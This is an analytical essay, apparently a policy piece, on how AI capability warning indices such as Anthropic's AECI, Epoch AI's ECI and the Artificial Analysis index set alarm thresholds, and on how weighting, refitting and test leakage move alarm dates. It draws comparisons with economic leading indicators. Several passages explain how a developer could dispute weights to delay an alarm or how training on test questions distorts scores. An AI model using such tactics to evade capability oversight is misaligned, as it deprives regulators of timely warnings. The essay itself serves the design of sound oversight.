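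Removing benchmark families is a better test of that, but the card gives no slope ratios from it or from the walk-forward analysis. Its descriptions of the results are also hard to reconcile. The methods section says the removals confirmed the "relative stability" of the slope ratio, while the conclusion says the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes". These could both be true if the bend always pointed upward but varied in steepness, though an alarm set at 2 depends on the steepness.

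Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left few for estimating its score precisely. The external and internal data also share few models and benchmarks. A few decisions about which hard tests to include could therefore have greatly affected the one score that produced the bend.

Ho and colleagues' simulations give a reason for caution about any single bend of this kind. Their method wrongly reported an acceleration in 14 to 54 per cent of simulations without one, depending on how noisy the scores were and how long a period they covered. Noise also affected detection time more than the size of a real acceleration did. Raising noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long, while a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was detected about as quickly as a twofold one.

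### Why the bend did not count as an alarm

Anthropic accepted that its capability trajectory had bent upward but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. Its four reasons mostly concern the cause of the bend, so better weights would not have settled that question.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they attributed those gains to human research done without much help from AI. Anthropic describes this as its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the research is sensitive. External reviewers received more detail.

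It also points out that the slope is a lagging measure. A jump in Mythos Preview's score reflects the tools Anthropic had while building it, and the model's own contribution to research would show up only in its successors' scores. This is correct, but it is an awkward defence of a warning measure, because if the index can reveal an acceleration only one generation late, that is a reason to respond to it sooner.

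The third reason concerns productivity. Technical staff who answered a survey estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI (geometric mean). Anthropic argues that research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and estimates that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. Anthropic reports that METR later suspected the staff had overestimated their gains, which would strengthen the company's case.

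Some employees claimed in the first weeks that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases the model had carried out a method that a person had specified.

Anthropic based its overall judgement mainly on evidence from outside the index, which was that staff who used the model every day did not find it close to replacing them. The company said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. The index prompted an investigation and people decided the outcome. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method this way, but it means that no value of the slope ratio would have triggered anything automatically.

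### The index after Mythos Preview

Anthropic has reported the AECI for most of its later models. If AI had begun to speed up research, each new model should have scored further above the old trend.

Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the old line, well within the normal error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, gave that model 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Those scores used only 11 evaluations, down from 25 at earlier launches, so each evaluation counted for more. The slope ratios did not change, because Anthropic calculates them from models that set a new high, and neither Opus model did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that model did not advance the company's frontier either. The table shows the three models since Mythos Preview that scored above it.

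| Model | Month | AECI as first published | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 46 |

Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, and took this as evidence against self-reinforcing acceleration. By September, it had concluded that the Mythos Preview jump was a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

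The scores support this reading, but not strongly. Mythos 5 was 2.4 points above Mythos Preview after about two months, and a trend of 13.6 points a year would have added 2.3. On the September figures, Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points above Mythos 5 after nearly three months, and the trend would have added about 3. Over three months, a doubled pace would add only about 3 points more than the old one, which is less than the margin of error on any of these scores. Several more releases would have to match the trend before the index could rule out a doubling.

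The analysis involves some discretion beyond the choice of benchmarks. In April, Anthropic measured slope ratios at three breakpoints. Its later graphs show a single line fitted to the models before Mythos Preview, and the text compares how far each new model is above that line. In July, Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation as a model that did not advance the frontier. Its score was nominally the highest so far, but Anthropic considered the difference from Mythos 5 too small to be meaningful. Two months later, Anthropic described Opus 5 as its previous frontier. With so few points on the trend line, including or excluding one can change the slope.

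Adding benchmarks can also change which model triggers an alarm. Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it updates the data. Between June and September, the number of benchmarks behind Mythos 5's score rose from 67 to 97, and its score fell from 161.3 to 159.5. Opus 5's score fell from 162.1 to 160.7. Anthropic notes that such shifts are well within its error bars, but on the figures first published, an alarm set at 161 would have gone off in June with Mythos 5. On the September figures, neither model reaches 161, and the alarm goes off with Mythos 5.1, almost three months later.

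### Evidence from financial stress indices

Economists who build financial stress indices can check weighting schemes against a record of actual trouble in the markets.

In a 2006 paper, Mark Illing and Ying Liu of the Bank of Canada compared ways of weighting an index of financial stress in Canada, built from daily data on banks, foreign exchange, bonds and shares. To judge the versions, they surveyed policymakers and economists inside the Bank about which past events had been stressful for the Canadian financial system. They combined the indicators in several ways, including factor analysis, equal weights on indicators scaled to the same variance, and weights based on how much credit each market supplies. For each version, they counted the stressful episodes it missed and the false ones it produced. The credit weights matched the survey best.

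This result favours weights with an economic rationale over weights based only on correlations. An AI equivalent of credit weights might be based on how widely people use each capability, though the profession indices at Artificial Analysis show the drawback of that approach for rare dangers. The comparison is partly circular, because the survey helped to select the indicators and then served as the test. The survey answers are also opinions from people at one institution, who may have remembered the episodes the Bank was watching at the time.

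Simone Arrigoni, Alina Bobasu and Fabrizio Venditti published a broader comparison as a European Central Bank working paper in 2020 and as a journal article in 2022. They used monthly data for 18 advanced and emerging economies, which account for about 70 per cent of world output. For each country they built some indices of financial conditions from simple averages and others from factor models whose parameters change over time. They tested how well each index captured the risk of a severe downturn and predicted banking and currency crises.

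The simple averages did at least as well as the factor models, and generally better, as the forecast combination puzzle would suggest. They were good enough for general conditions, but the best index for anticipating banking crises gave extra weight to the indicators closest to such crises, measures of financial stress that the economists chose by judgement.

Neither comparison measures how many months the weights move an alarm, and a safeguard tied to a date would depend on that. An index can also predict crises well on average and still warn late of the most important one.

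### Drawing many sets of weights

Comparing five schemes tests only five of the many possible sets of weights. Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola, then at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out a more thorough method in 2005. They treated each disputed choice in building an index, such as the weights or the normalisation, as uncertain. A computer then picked a value for every choice at random, calculated the index, and repeated this many times. They applied the method to the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which compares how well countries create and use technology, and reported the range of ranks each country could get.

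For a warning index, the outcome to record is the alarm date. Suppose the builder has no view about the weights in the worked example and treats every set of four positive weights that sums to 1 as equally likely. With a threshold of 2.0, we can calculate the share of these sets that produces each alarm date exactly, without a simulation.

| Alarm date | Share of weight sets |
|---|---|
| Q5 | 2% |
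| Q6 | 31% |
| Q7 | 36% |
| Q8 | 31% |

No single quarter has a majority, but every possible set of weights gives an alarm by the eighth quarter, because all four indicators are above 2.0 in that quarter. The choice of weights can change the date by up to nine months but cannot prevent the alarm.

Drawing from all possible weights is too broad, because it includes sets that nobody would defend, such as 97 per cent on one indicator. The builder could instead draw from the answers of an expert panel or from a range around the published weights. Narrowing the range does not help much in this example, because the alarm can still come in the sixth, seventh or eighth quarter when every weight has to be between 0.15 and 0.35.

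The thresholds should vary with the weights for the same reason as before. With the matched threshold of 5.06 typical errors, no set of weights gives an alarm before the fifth quarter, and an index made up entirely of C would give no alarm in the eight quarters. The range of possible dates is therefore wider than in the table, with no latest date within the data.

Saisana and her colleagues also worked out how much of the variation each choice caused. They fixed one choice, averaged the outcome over all the others, and measured how much that average changed as the fixed choice changed. We can do the same for the five weighting schemes and the two ways of setting the threshold, which give ten alarm dates. The weights alone account for 92 per cent of the variance in the interpolated dates. The threshold rule alone accounts for almost none, because matching brings some alarms forward and puts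 others back by about as much. The remaining 8 per cent comes from the combination of the two. A builder who tested only the threshold rule and averaged the results would wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

A test of how the weights move the alarm date should also vary the normalisation, the choice of indicators and the scale of each indicator. All three act partly by changing how much each indicator counts, so a test that varies only the stated weights will make the alarm date look more certain than it is.

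No one appears to have published a test that applies many sets of weights to an AI index and reports the resulting spread of alarm dates. Epoch AI gives uncertainty intervals for the ECI, but these describe a model's score on the existing set of benchmarks. Anthropic's 100 refits come closest, since leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks amounts to drawing a new set of weights. For each refit it has already run, the company could calculate the slope ratio at all three breakpoints and report how often the ratio exceeds 2. It could then repeat the exercise by drawing whole families of benchmarks instead of single ones, to show how often the bend depends on the mix of coding, science and computer use that its staff happen to track.

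## Fixing weights in advance or re-estimating them

Anthropic's refits of the AECI between June and September would have changed the date on which an alarm set at a score of 161 went off. Anyone who estimates an index's weights from data faces the same problem, because each model release brings new scores and they have to decide whether to update the weights to fit them.

### Four policies

An index builder can choose the indicators, baseline, weights and threshold once and apply them to every later reading. Under continuous refitting, she instead re-estimates the weights whenever new data arrive and recalculates the index for every past date, as Epoch AI does with the ECI.

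Scheduled revision with linking falls between fixing weights in advance and re-estimating them. The builder keeps the weights fixed until a preset date, then revises them. To convert the threshold, she works out how values on the old version of the index correspond to values on the new one.

The maintainer of a warning index can keep two indices, one with a fixed rule for issuing warnings and another that researchers refit as often as they like.

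### Why fix the rule in advance

A developer that must act when an alarm sounds has a financial reason to dispute the weights. Suppose the rule in the worked example uses inverse-variance weights but lets the parties revise them. In the sixth quarter the index is 2.28, above the threshold of 2.0. The developer objects that these weights neglect biology and proposes equal weights, which give 1.80. In the seventh quarter equal weights give 2.20, so the developer argues that biological weapons are far worse than the other dangers and proposes threat weights, which give 1.87. Both proposals are defensible, but together they delay the alarm by half a year. A regulator who wanted an early alarm could likewise propose weights that raise the index. If the parties have to settle the weights before the readings arrive, neither knows which weights will suit it.

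Another reason to fix weights in advance is that weights fitted to past data also fit its noise. Suppose an analyst has 60 quarters of history and tests 55 candidate indicators, none of which is related to the outcome. The best of them will typically have a correlation of about 0.33 with the outcome by chance. An index built from the few best indicators will appear to work over the quarters used to build it, but it will have no predictive value afterwards.

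To find out how much an index depends on hindsight, an analyst has to examine its vintages, the figures as they stood on each past date.

### The American leading index in real time

Economists have tested the Leading Economic Index, which the US Commerce Department ran until the Conference Board took over in 1995, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1991) notes that earlier studies had tested forecasts either on the data used to fit them or on later data. Diebold and Rudebusch instead used vintages, which are the figures a forecaster would have had at the time. The vintage for December 1968, for example, holds the monthly values from January 1959 to October 1968 as they stood that December. The index helped to predict industrial production when they used revised figures, but not when they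 used the vintages. They suspected that officials had changed the index's components over the years to fit past data better.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003) dispute this in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*. Both worked for the Conference Board, so they had an interest in the answer, but their tests are detailed. They extended the record to 407 monthly vintages, up to October 2002, and forecast a broad measure of current economic activity one, three and six months ahead. They then tested whether adding the leading index to a forecast based only on recent growth reduced the errors. The table gives the average reduction in squared error over 36 forecasting equations.

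| Forecast period | Components of the index | Reduction with revised data | Reduction with data available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–2002 | As published | 34% | 8% |
| 1968–1988 | As published | 37% | 8% |
| 1989–2002 | As published | 20% | 10% |
| 1989–2002 | 1989 list throughout | 14% | −2% |
| 1989–2002 | 1996 list throughout | 15% | 12% |

Over the whole period, hindsight made the index look about four times as useful as it was. Changes to the list explain only part of the gap, which remains when the list stays the same, though it is much smaller for the 1996 list. Statistical agencies also revise the underlying data. McGuckin and Ozyildirim could reproduce the negative result with Diebold and Rudebusch's kind of equation, which predicts monthly levels and changes. Their own equations use growth over spans of up to nine months, and they attribute the disagreement to this difference.

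A later study, *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), also found that the index predicted industrial production in real time from 1989 to 2009. It criticises analyses that combine vintages of the index with final figures for past output. McGuckin and Ozyildirim combined them and acknowledge that this makes it harder for the index to show any benefit. So the claim that the index was useless in real time looks too strong, but the claim that revised data exaggerate its predictive power has held up.

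The last two rows of the table also bear on whether to revise. In 1996 the Conference Board replaced the 1989 list of 11 components with a list of 10, adding the gap between long and short interest rates and dropping a volatile series of materials prices. If the 1989 list had stayed in use until 2002, it would have made forecasts slightly worse than using no index. McGuckin and Ozyildirim considered the years after 1996 too few to analyse separately, but their averages imply that, roughly, the old list made forecasts at least 30 per cent worse than no index in those years, while the new list made almost no difference. Revising therefore avoided a loss of accuracy, but the gain credited to the new list came from years before the Conference Board adopted it.

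Across the six recessions since 1959, the old index turned down an average of 12 months before the recession, and the revised index turned down 9 months before. The revision also removed two false signals. Both changes are calculated with hindsight, since readers at the time saw the old version. Updating only the factors that scale each component, which act as its weights, made very little difference, so in this index the choice of components mattered far more than re-estimating their weights.

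### A frozen index and the recession of 1990

From May 1989, the economists James Stock and Mark Watson published forecasts from a model they had fixed in advance. They forecast economic growth over the next six months and the probability that the economy would be in recession six months later. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) describes the model, which they estimated on data from January 1959 to September 1988 using seven leading indicators selected from a short list of 55.

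The model did very well on the data used to build it. In 251 months it put the probability of a recession six months ahead below 25 per cent, and the economy was in recession six months later in only four of those cases. Its growth forecasts also did well at first on new data, with a typical error of 1.35 percentage points up to April 1990, less than half the 2.89 of the earlier period.

The recession then began in July 1990. The August forecast was for growth of 3.6 per cent a year over the following six months, but activity fell at a rate of 7.3 per cent. Using data up to June, the model put the probability of recession at only 5 per cent for each month from August to February. The six-month-ahead probability never rose above 14 per cent in 1990. Its highest value since the model was frozen had been 32 per cent, in March 1989, and no recession followed that. From May 1990 to April 1991,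 the typical error in the growth forecasts was 6.26 points, about twice the error on the original data.

Stock and Watson traced the failure to the indicators, after ruling out their definition of a recession and the mathematics of the model. Before the three previous recessions, ten-year government bonds had yielded 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points less than one-year bonds, but in July 1990 they yielded 0.38 points more. In an earlier version of the paper, Stock and Watson (1992) attributed the failure partly to relying on financial indicators in a recession that did not follow especially tight monetary policy.

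Refitting would probably not have helped Stock and Watson. Almost all of the 45 indicators they examined had missed the 1990 downturn. The few that caught it, such as building permits, consumer expectations and stock prices, had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s, so no analysis of the record in 1989 would have singled them out. Refitting after 1990 could also have made later warnings worse. *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform during the 2001 Recession?* (Stock and Watson, 2003) lists gaps between interest rates among the few indicators that signalled that recession. An analyst who had dropped them because of 1990 would have lost one of the useful warnings in 2001.

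Freezing the model did not prevent the failure, but it kept the published forecasts for August 1990 on the record. A model refitted in 1991 could have shown a respectable probability of recession for the same month. Stock and Watson also did something close to keeping two indices. From the middle of 1990, they tracked a second version that used no financial indicators, while continuing to publish the first.

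### Tests that stop working

The case for revising weights is stronger for AI than for business cycles, because AI tests soon stop measuring ability well. When a test is saturated, its score stops rising but it keeps its weight. Suppose the test behind general benchmarks (A) in the worked example has a ceiling of 1.6, which models reach in the fourth quarter. Under equal weights, the index is 1.90 in the seventh quarter instead of 2.20, and the alarm comes a quarter late, although the models are just as capable as in the original example. If developers train models on a test's questions, the score rises without any gain in ability, and the alarm comes too early. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may overestimate some models because their developers have optimised for particular benchmarks.

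Indicators can also disappear, which may force changes even to an index that its builder meant never to alter. The American leading index lost net business formation in the 1970s, when the agency that measured it stopped doing so. AI indices often use one model to grade the answers of another, and the company that owns the grader can withdraw it. Artificial Analysis had to change graders twice for this reason while version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index was in use.

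Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the versions of the index since version 1.0 in January 2024. Version 2.0 followed in February 2025. In August, version 2.1 replaced two maths tests with a newer one and a test of following instructions, and a day later version 2.2 added a test of reasoning over long documents. Version 3.0, in September, added tests of agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. Artificial Analysis then published nine versions in 2026, ending with 5.0.1 in November. The table shows the weights of the four categories. The firm renamed the first category "knowledge work" in version 5.0.

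| Version | Month in 2026 | Agents or knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Private tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | not stated |
| 4.1 | June | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | 18% |
| 4.2 | September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 5.0 | October | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

Private tests are ones whose questions or answers are not public, which makes them harder to train on. The firm published the private shares for versions 4.2 and 4.3. The other two shares are sums of the weights of the tests it treats as private. These tests include FrontierCode 2.0, a set of programming tasks that Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a private benchmark. The rise in the private share from 18 to 60 per cent in four months helps protect the index from gaming, but outsiders can check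 less of it.

Artificial Analysis has given reasons for most of the changes to its index. Version 4.0 dropped three staple benchmarks, and VentureBeat wrote that the tests used to rank models were going out of date almost as fast as the models improved. Version 4.1 removed the instruction-following test because it no longer separated the leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With version 4.3, the firm wanted to bring the index closer to real work, add private tests and reduce saturation.

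The category weights in version 5.0 have returned to their January values, but the tests have changed. The firm has replaced or removed eight of the ten tests in version 4.0 and issued new versions of the other two.

### Scores that fall when the index changes

The same model can score very differently from one version to the next.

| Model | Earlier version | Score | Later version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
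| Claude Fable 5 | 4.1 | 60 | 4.3 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.1.1 | 63 | 4.3 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.1.1 | 61 | 4.3 | 53 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.3.2 | 38 | 5.0 | 26 |

If a government had set an alarm at 55 on version 4.1.1, the first three models would all have triggered it. On version 4.3, published weeks later, the highest score was 53, so no model would have triggered the alarm, although nobody had made any model safer. The order also changed, with Claude Opus 5 going from two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to two points behind.

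These falls do not show the effect of the new weights, because the firm also changed the tests. Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, it moved weight from agents and coding to general ability, but it added two tests, dropped a science test and replaced two others with harder ones. Only the update from 4.2 to 4.3 replaced tests, two of them, without changing any weights.

An analyst can isolate the effect of changing the weights by applying the old and new weights to the same results. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model architectures, gives Mistral Large 4's results by category on version 5.0 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. These average 26 with equal weights and would average 28 with the category weights of version 4.3. The change in category weights therefore explains perhaps 2 of the 12 points the model lost, and harder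 tests probably explain most of the rest. The calculation is rough because the firm also moved one test between categories and changed the weights within them.

Even a change in grading can affect a score. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its graders and one test in August, and scores rose slightly because the new graders were more reliable.

### What refitting does to the Epoch Capabilities Index

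Epoch AI does not issue numbered versions of this kind, because it refits the whole index whenever it adds results. It warns that a model's score may therefore shift slightly even if the model has not been retested. For example, o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 142.3 in one edition of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in a later one. If the index rises by about 14 points a year, this 0.4-point difference equals about ten days of progress.

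The way Epoch AI fixes the scale determines which models shift most. Epoch AI first estimates everything on a raw scale on which the benchmark difficulties must add up to zero. Adding a very hard benchmark therefore lowers the raw value of every model, so raw values from two editions are not comparable. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If C is a model's raw capability, and C_S and C_G are those of the two anchors, its published value is

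ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_S) / (C_G − C_S)

This cancels any change that moves all models together or stretches all the distances between them by the same factor. It does not cancel a change in the distance between the two anchors relative to the other distances. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw value of 1.0, GPT-5 has 3.0, and a new model has 4.5, which gives the new model an ECI of 165. If further results raise GPT-5's raw value to 3.2 and the other two stay the same, the new model's ECI falls to 161.8. A model with a raw value of 2.0, halfway between the original anchor values, falls only from 140 to 139.1.

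An alarm set at 163 would have sounded before the refit but not after it, because of new information about an older model. Scores furthest above the anchors move most, and those are the scores that set off alarms. Since o1 lies between the anchors, its small shift is a poor guide to how stable the scores of frontier models are. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the two calibration points, which would change the scale for every model.

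A builder who sets a threshold on a continuously refitted index needs a rule for which edition's values to use. The simplest rule is to use each model's value as first published and never withdraw an alarm because of a later refit. But then two models with the same capability can fall on opposite sides of the threshold because Epoch AI published their values in different months.

### Linking an old version to a new one

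Linking keeps a threshold meaningful when the tests change. Testing companies link their exams every year so that a score means the same as it did last year.

Suppose an index uses a scale like the ECI's, with an alarm threshold of 3.0 and, for simplicity, a slope of 1 for every test. Two of its five tests have saturated, and the builder wants to replace them with harder ones. The other three, P, Q and R, are the anchor tests, which keep the same questions, instructions and grader.

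She begins with a two-quarter overlap period, running every new model on all seven tests so that each gets a value on both versions of the index. She has to start before the best models get nearly everything right on the old tests, because after that their values on the old version will be too uncertain to compare.

She then fits the new version separately. Its zero point is arbitrary, so P, Q and R get different difficulty values than in the first fit. Since the tests have not changed, the difference between the two sets of values measures the distance between the two scales. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the questions in R have leaked into the training data of new models.

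| Anchor test | Difficulty, old fit | Difficulty, new fit | Difference | New fit if R leaked | Difference if R leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Q | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| R | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 2.3 |

Without a leak, every anchor is 1.5 lower on the new scale, so the threshold of 3.0 becomes 1.5. The builder checks this on the models from the overlap period. Suppose three of them had values of 2.4, 2.7 and 3.3 on the old version and 0.9, 1.3 and 1.7 on the new one. Adding 1.5 to the new values gives 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2, all within 0.1 of the old ones, and only the third model passes the threshold on both versions.

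If R has leaked, it looks easier than it is. The average difference across the three anchors becomes 1.77, which puts the threshold on the new scale at 1.23 instead of 1.5. If the index climbs by 1.0 a year, the alarm sounds about three months too early. The builder can catch this by comparing the anchors' differences. If each estimated difficulty has a standard error of 0.1, two differences should normally be within about 0.4 of each other, but R's is 0.8 away from those of P and Q. She drops R from both the link and the index, since the leak inflates the models' scores as well.

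The check fails if all the anchors drift together. Developers who train on every public test could make P, Q and R look easier by the same amount. Private anchors make this less likely. She can also rerun an old model with fixed, public parameters. If its scores change, the grader or the testing software must have changed. Rerunning it will not reveal a leak, though, because the old model never saw the leaked questions.

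When the new version stretches the scale as well as shifting it, a single difference is not enough. The builder then compares the mean and standard deviation of the same models on both versions:

c_new = m_new + (s_new / s_old) × (c_old − m_old)

Here c is the threshold, m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. If the overlap models average 42 on the old version with a standard deviation of 10, and 30 on the new one with a standard deviation of 8, a threshold of 55 becomes 40.4.

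An outsider could crudely link versions of the Artificial Analysis index. The three leading models lost 10 points on average between versions 4.1 or 4.1.1 and version 4.3, which would turn a threshold of 60 into about 50. All three meet the threshold both times. But their individual losses were 10, 12 and 8, and no conversion of scores can reproduce a reversed ranking. Linking also assumes that both versions measure the same ability. An index that moves towards office work and away from exam questions partly measures something else, so a linked threshold gives a false impression of continuity.

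Errors also build up over a chain of links. If each link has an independent standard error of 1 point, the eight links needed to join nine versions have a combined standard error of 2.8 points. Comparing the first and last versions directly would avoid this, but if an index has no tests in common with its version from ten months earlier, a direct comparison requires running the old tests again.

### A protocol for changing the index

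A workable compromise is to freeze the alarm rule, refit a research index beside it, and move improvements into the alarm rule only at scheduled revisions. Before the first reading, the builder writes rules stating what justifies replacing a test, such as the three strongest models all scoring above 90 per cent, the owner withdrawing a grader, or new models doing much better on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty. None of these conditions depends on how close the index is to its threshold, so nobody can use them to avoid an imminent alarm. The rules should also name the method for estimating new weights and the last date of the data it may use.

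During the overlap period, both versions run and either can set off the alarm. This adds fewer false alarms than one might expect. If each version has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, and their errors correlate at 0.9, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is about 7 per cent. Requiring both to agree would lower the rate but would let a faulty new version block a correct warning from the old one.

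The builder should also archive every vintage, including the raw scores, weights, graders and dates. McGuckin and Ozyildirim could hold the list of components constant only from 1989 onwards, because the Commerce Department did not archive the component data electronically before then. Anthropic's walk-forward refits are an attempt to rebuild such vintages for the AECI afterwards. Raschka's gallery already provides part of such an archive for the Artificial Analysis index. It keeps the totals from version 4.3.2, as they stood on 24 October 2026, beside those from version 5.0, with the date of each. The overlap between versions can be small. Of 87 models in the gallery with a page at Artificial Analysis, only 15 had a total on version 5.0 in early November.

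Closing that gap by running an old version of the index in parallel adds a cost for every model. In September, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of one task in its index at $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1. If the 5,156 tasks in version 5.0 cost the same, a full run would cost about $17,000 for GPT-6 Astra and $39,000 for Claude Fable 5.1. A government could easily afford this, but a small research group might not. Money does not help when a company has withdrawn a model. Claude Fable 5, for example, led the rankings in June 2026 when nobody could use it.

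The more serious drawback is that a frozen rule misses whatever its builder left out, as Stock and Watson's did in 1990. If the research index rises sharply while the frozen one stays flat, the builder has evidence of danger but no alarm. One remedy is to let an expert panel declare an alarm based on other evidence but never cancel one that the frozen rule has triggered. This sacrifices some of the certainty that fixing the weights was meant to provide, because developers can no longer be sure that a low index frees them from obligations. It also leads to more false alarms, which are easier to accept for the most severe threats.
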